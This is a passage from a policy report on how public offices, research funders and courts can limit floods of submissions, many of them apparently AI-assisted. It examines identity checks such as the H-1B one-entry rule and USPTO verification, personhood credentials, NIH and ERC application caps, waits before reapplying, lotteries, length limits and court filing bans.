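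In countries with a national digital identity, the state or a bank checks a person once and issues a login that other offices accept. Schmitz and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 jurisdictions with some form of this system, though the systems vary greatly in maturity. The login can also save honest filers work, because an office can fill in details the state already holds. But if every office uses the same number for a person, officials can also link that person's benefit claims to their complaints and political comments. A country without such a system may need years to build one, so this approach can't help it with a flood that has already begun.

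### The H-1B visa lottery

The American H-1B visa program provides the clearest evidence that counting people can shrink a queue. The visa lets employers hire foreign workers for skilled jobs, and Congress limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new visas a year. When demand exceeds that limit, the immigration service, USCIS, holds a lottery. Employers enter it by submitting a short online registration for each worker.

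Until 2024, every registration was a ticket, and any number of employers could register the same worker. If one ticket has a chance p of winning, k tickets give the worker a chance of roughly:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each ticket has a 25% chance of being drawn, a worker with four tickets has a 68% chance of being selected. Some employers were registering workers they had no real job for, just to raise the workers' odds.

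The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the advantage of multiple registrations in the H-1B lottery for fiscal 2025, held in March 2024. Under DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), each worker enters the draw once, regardless of how many employers register them. Employers must give the number of the worker's passport or other travel document, and no worker may be registered under more than one document. A year later, the fee for each registration rose from $10 to $215. SHRM's *USCIS H-1B Registration Begins March 7* confirms this timing, so the two changes can be examined separately.

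| Fiscal year | Rule and fee | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people registered more than once | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One ticket per registration, $10 | 758,994 | 408,891 | about 450,000 |
| 2025 | One entry per person, $10 | 470,342 | 47,314 | about 442,000 |
| 2026 | One entry per person, $215 | 343,981 | 7,828 | about 339,000 |

The registration counts come from Faegre Drinker's *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead*. The number of people in 2024 comes from a DHS table in the Federal Register (2025), which lists each lottery under the previous year. The two later figures come from Locke Immigration's *H-1B Visa Registrations Drop 27%*.

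In the first year of the new H-1B rule, registrations fell by 38%, but the number of people in the visa draw fell by less than 2%. The average number of registrations per worker fell from 1.70 to 1.06, according to Faegre Drinker's *USCIS Announces H-1B Cap Has Been Reached for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). Nearly all of the drop in registrations therefore came from fewer duplicates.

In the second year, registrations fell by another 27%, or about 126,000, but this time the number of people also fell, by 23%. If the average number of registrations per worker had stayed the same, the loss of those people would have accounted for about 110,000 of the lost registrations. The one-entry rule can explain little of the drop, because few duplicates were left to remove.

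The higher fee is the likely cause of the drop, but this is unproven. Employers may also have wanted fewer foreign workers that year, and no comparison group kept the $10 fee. It is also unclear which employers dropped out. Many of the missing registrations may have been speculative, since $215 would hardly matter to a company about to pay a skilled worker's salary, but small firms with poor odds might also have given up.

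Registrations fell again for fiscal 2027, to 211,600, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. By then the government had weighted the lottery towards better-paid workers and put a $100,000 fee on many workers hired from abroad, as Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) reports. Because these changes could also have reduced registrations, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of identity checks.

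The passport rule worked so well mainly because it made a second registration worthless. The passport was only a way to count each worker once. The rule also took little work to run, because an employer enters a passport number at the start and sends evidence of the document only if the worker is selected. USCIS can then refuse or revoke the visa petition if the details do not match. A research funder could similarly check the identity of shortlisted applicants only. This would not work for a complaints office, which has to read every complaint. The threat of losing a visa also does not apply to people who comment under a false name.

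DHS's first draft would have excluded people who cannot get a passport, such as stateless people and refugees, and commenters objected. The final rule accepts other travel documents if they are valid for entering the United States. USCIS may also make allowances when someone changes their name on marriage or replaces a stolen passport.

### Trademark filers and complaint portals

In most offices, people can still gain from filing more than once, so they have a reason to work around identity checks. Since August 2022, for example, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has required people who file trademark forms electronically to verify their identity. Lawyers' support staff were exempt at first and used accounts sponsored by a lawyer. Other people abused those accounts, so the office extended the check to support staff in January 2024 to help enforce what USPTO's *Requiring Identity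 Verification for Attorney-Sponsored Accounts* (2023) calls the "one person, one account" rule.

Filers can comply by matching a selfie to an identity document through a company called ID.me, which deletes the selfie after 24 hours. Those who dislike face matching can instead have a short video interview or verify on paper, according to USPTO's *Safeguarding the trademark community against fraud with identity verification*.

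Identity verification does not show who is using a verified account. Mondaq's *Trademark Scam Series 2 Attorney Credential Spoofing* reports that bad actors wrote to American lawyers on LinkedIn offering, in effect, to rent their credentials. The application form also lets a filer enter any lawyer's name and licence number, though examiners check credentials later. USPTO's *Identity verification* now warns customers not to verify an account that someone else created for them.

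IPWatchdog's *USPTO Targets Removal of 10,500 Trademarks for Fraudulent Submissions, Scam Billing Practices* (2026) reports that before the USPTO's identity checks began, several people shared one account and used it to file more than 4,900 applications in 14 months, often three minutes or less apart. In 2025 the office cancelled more than 52,000 applications and registrations connected to one foreign firm, which had misused the credentials of cooperating American lawyers. In March 2026 it took action against a company linked to 16 accounts, all apparently controlled through one email address.

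These totals count only what investigators found, and at least some of the filings predate the checks, so the totals don't measure how many false filings the checks prevented. More certainly, the office can now trace abuse to an account and act on it. According to a USPTO (2025) presentation, verified accounts let staff identify who is filing, monitor their behavior, and suspend their access. The agency evidently thinks this worthwhile, because USPTO's *Effective tomorrow* (2025) announced that the requirement would extend to all users of its patent filing system in September 2025 and that guest access would end.

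Consumer complaint portals can use a lighter check, because the company named in a complaint knows who its customers are. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints to banks and lenders, has traditionally published a complaint once the company confirms the relationship or after 15 days, whichever comes first. This check should expose invented customers of a small lender, but it is far less useful for credit reporting agencies, which hold files on most American adults. A company's confirmation also doesn't show whether the complaint came from the customer or from someone using the customer's name.

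### Real people who fail the check

GSA, which runs the government login service Login.gov, has measured how often document and face checks reject real people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 volunteers. Each volunteer tried five commercial products in random order, using their own mobile device to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. The researchers gave the products code names. They reviewed every attempt by hand to exclude fraud, so a rejection almost always meant a mistake.

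| Product | Real people rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None reported |

Even the best product rejected one real person in ten. The study counts a product as equitable if every group's rejection rate is within a margin of the average, and the available sample sizes made those margins wide. Marmot's margin was 4.5 percentage points either way, so it could have rejected 14% of a group and still counted as equitable. Three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin. Only 576 volunteers were in that group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

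The true failure rate for the public could be higher, because the results leave out people who abandoned the study partway through, and everyone in it had a phone with a camera and an identity document. It could also be lower, because the volunteers never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a bad photograph. If failures were pure chance, a second attempt would cut Marmot's rate to about 1%, but a worn licence or a poor camera will probably fail again.

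The published results also exclude fraudulent attempts, so they don't show whether a product that rejects more real people stops more impostors. Nor can an agency use them to identify which company's product to buy. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) found TransUnion, Socure and Jumio among the companies in GSA's privacy assessment for the study, but no public information links them to the code names. A buyer would have to run its own test, preferably on the people it serves.

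Identity checks can harm people who need money at once, as happened in American unemployment insurance. The checks were a response to real fraud, which GAO later estimated at between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits. At the end of 2020, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims it considered suspicious and asked the claimants to prove who they were. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

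More than half of the suspended claims therefore belonged to people who were owed money and had to wait for it. The other 500,000 may not all have been fraudulent. A criminal who abandons a stolen identity and a laid-off cleaner who cannot get through the check look the same in the records, because neither completes it. An agency that counts every unfinished check as prevented fraud will therefore overstate how much fraud it stopped.

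A second way to verify identity, such as the trademark office's video interview or paper form, prevents much of this harm. It needs staff, and it has to be quick, because a paper process that takes six weeks is little help to someone whose rent is due within days.

### Comments without a name

A benefits office has to know whom it is paying, but an agency reading comments on a draft rule often doesn't need to know who wrote them. If an engineer points out a flaw in a safety calculation, the criticism is right or wrong regardless of the engineer's name.

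Giving a name can also be risky. When DHS proposed a new $103,265 charge on H-1B petitions in August 2026, it warned in its notice, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), that all comments would go online unchanged, including any personal information. A worker whose visa depends on an employer would take a risk by describing that employer's conduct under their own name. Employees who know about a safety problem, or people hiding from a violent partner, have similar reasons to stay anonymous.

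The US Administrative Procedure Act has no rules on verifying or disclosing commenters' identities, according to Martin (2019), in *GAO Assesses Public Commenter Identity Management*, so agencies decide for themselves. GAO looked at ten agencies that year and found that seven had internal policies on this, which they applied in different ways. Some agencies published only the comments in their online system, while others also held comments from elsewhere, and they treated duplicates differently.

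GAO's main concern in *Selected Agencies Should Clearly Communicate Practices Associated with Identity Information* was that agencies did not explain how they handle commenters' identity information. A reader who sees one name on a comment may not realise that the agency received thousands of copies under other names, and so may misjudge who took part. GAO's remedy, clear communication, would help researchers and journalists read a docket correctly, but it would not have exposed the false names in the net neutrality docket.

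Anonymity becomes a problem when decision-makers, like the South Coast board, care how many people hold a view. An agency could check names and then keep them private, but commenters would have to trust it never to leak them, and a court might order it to hand them over.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way to count people without learning who they are. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It has to meet two conditions: an issuer gives each person only one, and nobody can trace the holder's activity from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. One way to build it works like this:

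1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that a person is real and has no credential yet. The person's phone then stores a secret number that the issuer never sees.
2. When the person files something, the phone combines the secret with the name of the receiving office to make a code: code = f(secret, office).
3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics showing that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

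The function f always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly reverse it. Each person therefore has a single code at each office, unrelated to their codes at other offices. An office can limit each code to ten submissions, for example, without learning anyone's name. If the office used the docket number instead of its own name as an input to f, it also could not link a person's comments on different rules.

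The credential shows that a person stands behind a submission, but not that the person wrote it or agrees with it. Holders could rent out their credentials, as some trademark lawyers did, or let software file for them. Having several issuers also weakens the limit on submissions, since someone with credentials from three issuers could send 30 submissions under a cap of ten. The issuer still has to check people before giving them a credential, so those without documents may fail at that stage instead.

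The closest large project is the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that each member state must offer by the end of 2026. It lets people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of their identity card. The law behind it also provides for pseudonyms, but an office can use these to cap submissions per person only if each person is limited to one pseudonym for that office. Use of the wallet must remain voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who decline it, so European offices will need another way to accept submissions from them.

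### The example office with and without a cap

Suppose the example office introduces a document and face check that removes all 1,000 submissions under false names. That leaves 6,500 submissions, which take 3,250 hours to read. The backlog still grows by 4,500 submissions a month, mostly because the 20 heavy filers pass the check under their own names.

Adding a cap of ten submissions a month per person would cut the total to 2,700, or 1,350 hours of work. But a heavy filer who wants to keep sending 200 needs only 19 more names. With no check, those names are free, and with a phone check at 25 cents a number, they cost $4.75. With a document check, the filer has to find 19 real people willing to lend their identities, which would cost $380 a month at $20 each.

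The check would also wrongly reject some genuine filers, about 262 of the 2,500 if it performs as well as the best product in GSA's study. Offering each of them a 15-minute video call would take about 66 hours, a small part of the 500 hours the office saves by removing false names. With the worst product, the office would need to call about 1,328 people, taking 332 hours.

If the office asked for an identity document only after someone's second submission in a month, its genuine filers would not face the check, because they send one each. But a heavy filer could also avoid it by sending every submission under a new name.

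## Caps on applications to research funders

Research funders can easily enforce a cap per person because they already know who is applying. Every application names a lead researcher, and most come through a university. Applicants also have no legal right to a grant. NIH limits each lead researcher, or principal investigator, to six applications a year. The cap took effect in September 2025, along with NIH's ban on AI-developed text.

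### What counts towards NIH's six

NIH's cap covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions of rejected proposals, but not grants for training programmes and conferences, according to the agency's notice. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a university summary of NIH's answers to common questions, lists further exemptions, including loan repayment and some education grants. An application counts toward the cap once it passes an administrative check, before any reviewer reads it, and withdrawing it after review does not reduce the applicant's count.

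An application counts towards the year of the advisory council meeting it is submitted for. The council considers applications after peer review and meets in January, May and October, so a proposal sent in June 2026 counts towards 2027. Applications filed before the start date did not count, so the cap was looser in the first year than it will be in later years.

If three principal investigators lead a project together, the application counts once toward each investigator's cap. NIH does not limit how often a person can appear in another role, such as co-investigator or mentor.

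NIH's main evidence for the cap was that some researchers had sent more than 40 applications in one round, apparently with AI. The notice does not state how many did this or how NIH determined that they had used AI. They were unusual, since NIH reported that only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications.

### How much load the cap can remove

A cap removes only the applications above the limit. As a share of the total, that is:

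share removed = q × (h − k) ÷ m

NIH's announcement gives the share of applicants above the cap, 1.3%, but not the average number of applications they file or the average for all applicants. If all applicants average 1.5 a year and those above the cap of six average nine, the cap removes three applications from each of the heavy applicants, or 2.6% of the total (0.013 × 3 ÷ 1.5). If the heavy applicants average 15, it removes 7.8%. In either case, the saving would disappear if everyone else filed a tenth more.

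Application numbers since September 2025 are consistent with the cap having a small effect. The May 2026 round was the first submitted entirely under the cap, and it drew a record 33,640 applications, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). By early September, before the deadline for small businesses, NIH had already received more than 35,000 applications for the January 2027 round. A new yearly allowance also began with that round, so anyone who had used all six of their applications could apply again.

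Part of the apparent growth came from NIH moving applications to its central review office. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the office handled 66,697 applications in 2024 and in 2025 took over about 30,000 a year from other parts of the agency. Together these make about 97,000 a year, or 32,000 a round, so the May record was only about 4% above the earlier average. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also disrupted the calendar. Nobody knows how many applications NIH would have received without the cap.

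NIH's cap of six applications per researcher per year is more useful as protection against a small group submitting very large numbers. If 1,000 researchers learned to send 40 applications a year each, the cap would cut their total from 40,000 to 6,000. It would not prevent a general rise, because the average applicant could go from 1.5 applications a year to six without breaking the rule, which would quadruple the load.

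NIH has had to save time on each application instead. Panels used to discuss about half of proposals. After the shutdown they discussed only about a third, to clear the backlog, and NIH has kept the lower share, citing "an unprecedented number of grant applications". In a round the size of May's, that saves between 5,000 and 6,700 discussions. Three reviewers still write a critique of every proposal, so the time saved is mostly meeting time. Proposals in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, but their applicants lose the chance that a panel member will correct another reviewer's mistake.

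### Co-investigators and other ways round the cap

Applicants can easily get round the limit by using the uncapped roles. A laboratory head who wants to send 12 applications can lead six and be a co-investigator on six more led by a junior colleague. The junior colleague may have written those six, or may only have agreed to be named as the lead. NIH could look for people who appear in minor roles on dozens of applications, but that search would also pick up honest statisticians who help many teams.

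The counting rule also reduces the number of applications researchers can file when they share leadership. Three researchers who lead every project together can file six applications in total, but they can file 18 if each leads six and lists the other two as co-investigators. The rule has to work roughly this way, since a team could otherwise rotate names to multiply its allowance. However, it pressures large collaborations to name one leader even when several people lead.

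Early-career researchers seldom submit six applications on their own. They are more likely to reach the cap when a senior colleague adds them as a joint leader, which counts toward their six, or when they need several attempts. Someone who submits three proposals, then revises and resubmits each once after rejection, has used all six. The cap also disadvantages people who depend on small grants, because an application for a modest two-year project counts as much as one for a large research centre. A cap weighted by the money requested or the pages submitted would be fairer to them, though harder to explain.

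NIH has also suggested limiting how many research grants a person can hold at once. NIH's *Feedback Sought* (2026), which asked for comments by 3 August 2026, presents the limit as a way to spread money across more researchers. The limit could also reduce applications, because someone who had reached it would have little reason to apply for more grants. But it would not affect the far larger number of people who hold no grant and apply repeatedly to get one.

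### A European surge under a limit of one

The European Research Council (ERC), which gives large grants to individual scientists, has a much stricter cap. An applicant may normally submit only one proposal under its 2027 programme, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. Even so, its Starting Grants for early-career researchers drew 7,710 applications by October 2026, up from 4,807 a year earlier. Under this cap, almost all of the increase must come from additional applicants.

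Applications rose partly because the ERC made more people eligible. *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (Research POP, 2026) reports that researchers used to qualify between two and seven years after their doctorate and now qualify from the start until the tenth year. Applications had also grown by 22% and 13% in the two previous calls, according to *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (The Brussels Times, 2026). If they would have grown by 20% in this call anyway, that growth accounts for about 960 of the 2,903 extra applications, and the wider window could explain most of the other 1,940 or so. AI may have contributed to both parts.

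The ERC plans to fund at most 373 of these applicants, or 4.8%, compared with 8.8% the year before. Part of the drop comes from awarding fewer grants, since awarding 421, as in the previous call, would have given a rate of 5.5%. Poor odds don't discourage people much when the grant is so large. A Starting Grant is worth €1.5 million over five years, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). Even a 4.8% chance of winning one is therefore worth about €73,000 in research money, far more than the value of the time it takes to write a proposal.

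Other funders have had similar growth. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Wilsdon later said that early figures for 2026 suggested even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. Rees and Wilsdon say they cannot yet show how much of the increase AI caused, though its use in writing applications is clearly common. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a European Commission working paper on companies that apply to the EU's Horizon Europe programme, found signs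 of AI use in around 40% of proposal abstracts.

### Making unsuccessful applicants wait

The ERC also limits how soon people can reapply. In the first stage of review, its panels give proposals they do not shortlist a B or a lower score of C. For the ERC's three main grants, an applicant who gets a B must skip the next year's call, and one who gets a C must skip the next two years' calls (ERC 2026).

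This changes the filing model. With r for the chance of a low score and L for the value of the attempts a person would lose, someone applies if:

p × B > c + r × L

If applicants who score low must wait before reapplying, a researcher who is 10% likely to score low faces a tenth of that wait on average, and one who is 70% likely faces seven-tenths. The wait therefore burdens weak applicants more than strong ones, unlike a tedious form, and a chatbot cannot shorten it. The approach depends on whether applicants can judge their own chances and whether panels can tell good proposals from bad ones.

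In April 2026 the ERC announced that it would lengthen the wait before reapplying by a year for each score. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, wrote that some panels now had more than 250 proposals to assess, whereas the system had worked well with 50 to 150. The ERC had already added panel members, streamlined its procedure and asked researchers to wait until their ideas were ready, with limited success. Applicants who always reapplied as soon as they could and kept getting the same score would have applied a third less often with a B (one year in three instead of one in two) and a quarter less often with a C (one year in four instead of one in three).

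More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against the change, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Their strongest complaint was that it covered people who had already applied, so a researcher who got a B in 2025 and had expected to reapply in 2027 no longer could. The ERC withdrew the extra year of waiting for its main grants 13 days after announcing it, keeping wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. It has not settled the rules for 2028.

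The existing waits before rejected applicants can reapply may already slow growth after a busy year. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose about 31% in 2025 but only 3.9% in 2026, to 3,458 (ERC, 2026). Many of the people rejected in 2025 could not apply in 2026. Demand might have levelled off anyway, since most established researchers who wanted a grant may have applied already.

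Making rejected applicants wait before reapplying becomes less fair as success rates fall. If the Starting Grant panels shortlist three people for each grant, about 1,120 will go forward and nearly 6,600 will get a B or C. Under the present rules, all of them would miss the 2028 call, including many with good ideas. Early-career researchers have the most to lose because they are eligible for only a limited number of years, although the longer eligibility window helps.

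In 2009, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council tried a narrower cap, which applied to anyone who, within two years, had three or more proposals ranked in the bottom half by a panel or rejected before reaching one, and whose personal success rate was below 25%. The council first planned to exclude these people for a year but, after protests, let them submit one application in that time. It expected the policy to affect about 5% of applicants and remove about 10% of applications. It stopped accepting uninvited resubmissions at about the same time, so later changes in its numbers cannot be attributed to the cap alone.

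Rules that restrict applicants with low-rated proposals could catch fewer people as AI improves weak proposals. Rees and Wilsdon found that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. The British limit would still catch some people because it counts proposals ranked in the bottom half, but it would increasingly punish them for small differences between good applications.

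### Removing deadlines

The largest fall in applications came from removing fixed deadlines, without barring anyone from applying. Four earth science programmes at the US National Science Foundation began accepting proposals at any time. Eric Hand reported in *No pressure* (Science, 2016) that proposals fell by 59%, from 804 in 2014 to 327 between April 2015 and March 2016. A deadline prompts people to send whatever they have rather than wait months for the next one. Without a deadline, they can wait until the proposal is ready, and some never finish it.

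The first year probably exaggerates the effect, since some of the missing proposals may only have been late. The experiment also took place when a proposal took weeks to write and was easy to put off. Researchers who can draft one in an afternoon have less reason to delay, so the same change might have a smaller effect now. It may also favour people with regular time for research over those who finish a proposal only because a deadline forces them to free a week from teaching. But it is one of the gentlest ways to reduce a queue, because anyone who gives up can try again the next day.

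### Short outlines and lotteries

The scientists who opposed the ERC's longer waits wanted shorter first-stage proposals instead. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 full applications and three reviewers spend four hours each on every application, for a total of 12,000 hours. If the funder first asks for outlines that take each reviewer one hour, then invites the best 200 applicants to send full proposals, reviewing takes 3,000 + 2,400 = 5,400 hours. More people may apply because outlines are quicker to write, but reviewing still takes less time than before if the funder receives fewer than 3,200 outlines.

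The ERC would save less than this, because its panels already shortlist before evaluating proposals in depth. Applicants would gain more, since most would no longer write a full proposal that fails at the first stage. But an outline contains less of the detail that shows whether a researcher can carry out the work, and chatbots can easily write fluent summaries.

In a partial lottery, reviewers choose a group of strong proposals and the funder draws the winners from it at random. If ERC panels chose 1,000 of the 7,710 proposals, each of the 1,000 would have a 37% chance of funding. Reviewers would not have to rank proposals they cannot reliably tell apart, but they would still have to read all 7,710 to choose the group. A lottery may even attract applications, because a decent proposal that would never have come first has the same chance as the best once it is in the draw. If one researcher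 could enter several times, the lottery would also reward duplicates, as the H-1B visa draw did, so it needs a cap on applications per researcher as well.

Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants to a New Zealand health research scheme that draws lots among suitable proposals. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for that scheme, but most said it had not changed the time they spent on their application. The case for a lottery is therefore mainly about fairness. A lottery stops a panel from presenting an arbitrary choice as a judgement of merit, and it could help early-career researchers who lose close decisions to better-known applicants.

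Rees and Wilsdon propose that funders rely less on the written proposal and more on the track record of the researcher and team, with AI helping to compare candidates. A track record is harder to produce quickly, but early-career researchers have little to show. Most official responses so far have been milder. In the Science|Business article *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*, Denmark's science minister said the country was updating its code of research conduct. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, published a policy in 2024 that lets applicants use generative AI with care and forbids reviewers to use it. Neither measure limits the number of applications.

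### Caps on universities

Some funders limit the number of applications from each university instead of from each researcher, as the National Science Foundation has long done in its programme for research instruments. If ten people at a university want to apply and the limit is two, the funder receives two applications instead of ten, but a committee at the university still has to read ten outlines to choose them. The limit saves work overall only if the committee reads less carefully than the funder would.

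The committee may also know less about the subject, and its members may be the applicants' colleagues, rivals or heads of department. A junior researcher who loses at this stage may get no expert review and never appears in the funder's statistics. The effect also depends on the employer. At a small college where only two people want to apply, both go through, while a better proposal at a large university may come third and not be submitted. A funder could reduce these problems by requiring universities to publish how they choose and report how many people they turn away.

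### A cap of five at the example office

The example office's mix of filers differs from NIH's. Even after an identity check, most of its load comes from 20 heavy filers, so a cap greatly reduces the load at first. The table is based on the assumptions that every genuine filer eventually passes the check and that the heavy filers do not file under other people's names.

| Cap per person per month | Submissions left | Reading hours | Hours over capacity |
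|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,500 | 3,250 | 2,250 |
| Ten | 2,700 | 1,350 | 350 |
| Five | 2,600 | 1,300 | 300 |
| One | 2,520 | 1,260 | 260 |

A cap of five removes 1,950 hours of work, but the office is still overloaded. Of the 2,600 remaining submissions, 2,500 come from genuine filers who send one each, and no cap can reduce those without turning people away altogether. Tightening the limit from five to one saves only another 40 hours, and it would block anyone with a second problem in the same month. With a cap of five, the office would have to cut its reading time from 30 minutes to about 23 per submission, or find another 300 hours of staff time a month.

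## Length limits, filing bans and penalties

A monthly cap doesn't limit the length of submissions, and it restricts a first-time filer as much as someone who has wasted a court's time for years. Courts control length with page and word limits. They also use filing bans and fines against persistent abusers, and these don't burden other people.

### Page and word limits

Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limits the main brief in a US federal appeal to 30 pages or 13,000 words. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, has no fixed limit, though Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires "a short and plain statement of the claim". A clerk cannot refuse a paper over its form alone, so a judge has to strike out a complaint that is far too long, and usually lets the person file a shorter one.

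A length limit reduces the time it takes to read each submission. Suppose the example office reads a page in three minutes, so that ten pages take the usual half hour. If its original 1,500 filers began sending 15 pages each, it would need 1,125 hours a month, and a ten-page limit would bring that back to 750. Enforcing the limit takes almost no work, because an upload form can count words. Word limits work better than page limits, which people can get round with small type.

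People can also get round a length limit by sending more documents. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes Donald Sauve, a Minnesotan who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he filed a new one, written with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 other filings. A limit on the length of each document would still have allowed 50 short ones, so courts also need to limit the total filed in each case. Evidence should not count toward that total, since a worker claiming a year of unpaid wages may need to attach 52 payslips.

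Length limits are hardest on people who don't know which of their facts matter in law. A tenant with a mouldy flat may write four pages about her landlord's rudeness and one line about the date she reported the mould, then cut that line to meet the limit. People with a long history of illness or abuse have more to explain, and people writing in a second language often need more words. A chatbot can shorten a draft in seconds, so a tight limit mainly burdens people who write without that help. A form with a separate box for each necessary fact would be easier for them than a word limit alone, as would a simple way to ask for extra space.

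Judges can also save time by writing shorter replies. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned in an October 2026 ruling that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She was ruling in a civil case in which a man without a lawyer had told her he relied on AI. She wrote that courts were receiving "unduly lengthy and verbose" submissions in legal-sounding language that nobody could understand. She suspected that AI was used in at least some of them and also blamed it for a more aggressive tone.

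Griffin did not ban anyone or set a page limit. Her approach keeps the court open, but a person who gets two lines of reasons may not learn what was wrong with the claim, and may file it again. Judges and tribunal members must still read a submission before dismissing it with brief reasons. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that some judges and tribunal members already describe AI use as a significant new burden.

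### How a court bans a filer

A filing ban is an order that stops a named person from filing without someone else's approval. Florida's appeal courts issue them often, usually in these steps:

1. **Warning.** After several meritless and duplicate filings about the same cases, one Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) panel cautioned a litigant that any more could lead to a ban.
2. **Order to show cause.** The court tells the person that it is considering a ban and invites a response, as a Florida District Court of Appeal did in *Domingo Figueroa v. State of Florida* (2025).
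3. **Finding of abuse.** The judges consider the response and decide whether the filings are abusive, repetitive, malicious or frivolous. They can go ahead if the person does not reply. Lobree (2024), writing for another Florida panel, dismissed the appeals of a man who had ignored such an order and banned him from filing more in the same dispute without a lawyer.
4. **Ban.** The court orders its clerk to reject later filings unless they meet a condition.

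When Florida courts restrict a person's filings, they usually require a lawyer's signature on any new ones. On 18 November 2026 the state's Fourth District Court of Appeal imposed this condition on Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. He had filed more than 70 documents with a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). That is about four a month, so a monthly cap of five might never have affected him. The ban suits his case better because the judges could consider the content of his filings as well as their number.

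Many other courts let a banned person ask a judge for permission ("leave") to make each new filing. The judge reads a short request and decides whether the claim is arguable. This puts little burden on the filer, but someone who used to send 70 motions may now send 70 requests. Requiring a lawyer's signature shifts the screening from the court to a lawyer, but it also shuts out people who cannot afford one, even when they have a good claim. According to Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, the Fourth District's decision in *Avery* extended the signature requirement to appeals already under way, which the litigant would lose unless a lawyer took them on.

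A ban generally covers only the court that issued it. In September 2025, a Florida appeal court banned a man named Arce from filing papers about one of his family cases without a lawyer. He then petitioned the Florida Supreme Court, which had to reject his petition, ask him to show cause and sanction him itself.

### Constitutional limits on bans

Americans have constitutional rights to petition the government and to due process, and Florida's constitution also requires courts to be open to every person. Judges can therefore restrict a person's filings but cannot stop reading them just because they are tiresome. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), a federal appeals court set four conditions for a ban. The person must get notice and a chance to oppose it, and the judge must list the filings that justify it, find them frivolous or harassing, and make the order no wider than the abuse requires.

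Higher courts enforce limits on filing bans. In *Jacob Jones, Jr. v. State of Florida* (2017), a Florida District Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's order banning a man from filing anything more in his case without a lawyer, and the state conceded the order was a mistake. Florida's bans also tend to cover a single case or dispute, so a person banned over a divorce can still sue an employer.

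The order against Sauve was harsher. Judge Patrick Schiltz wrote 14 pages dismissing his second complaint and ordered that any future filings from him be shredded without further notice. Shredding saves more time than requiring permission to file, but nobody will notice if a shredded filing contains a good claim.

A ban based on abuse does not require proof that AI wrote anything. This matters because judges can be wrong about AI use or unable to prove it. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Fourth District condemned a family lawyer's motion as "AI slop", but she denied using AI to write court filings. The judges had also found the motion frivolous and late, which was reason enough to reject it whoever wrote it. Needing AI does not protect a filer from a ban either. *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer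 To Use AI* (Perez, 2026) reports that a Florida appeal court held in May 2026 that disability law did not entitle a man without a lawyer to use AI.

### The SEC's ban on frivolous award claims

Regulators can write similar bans into their own rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays people whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. They get 10% to 30% of the money collected, so a successful claim is usually worth at least $100,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is then worth $100 on average, far more than it costs to fill in a form with a chatbot.

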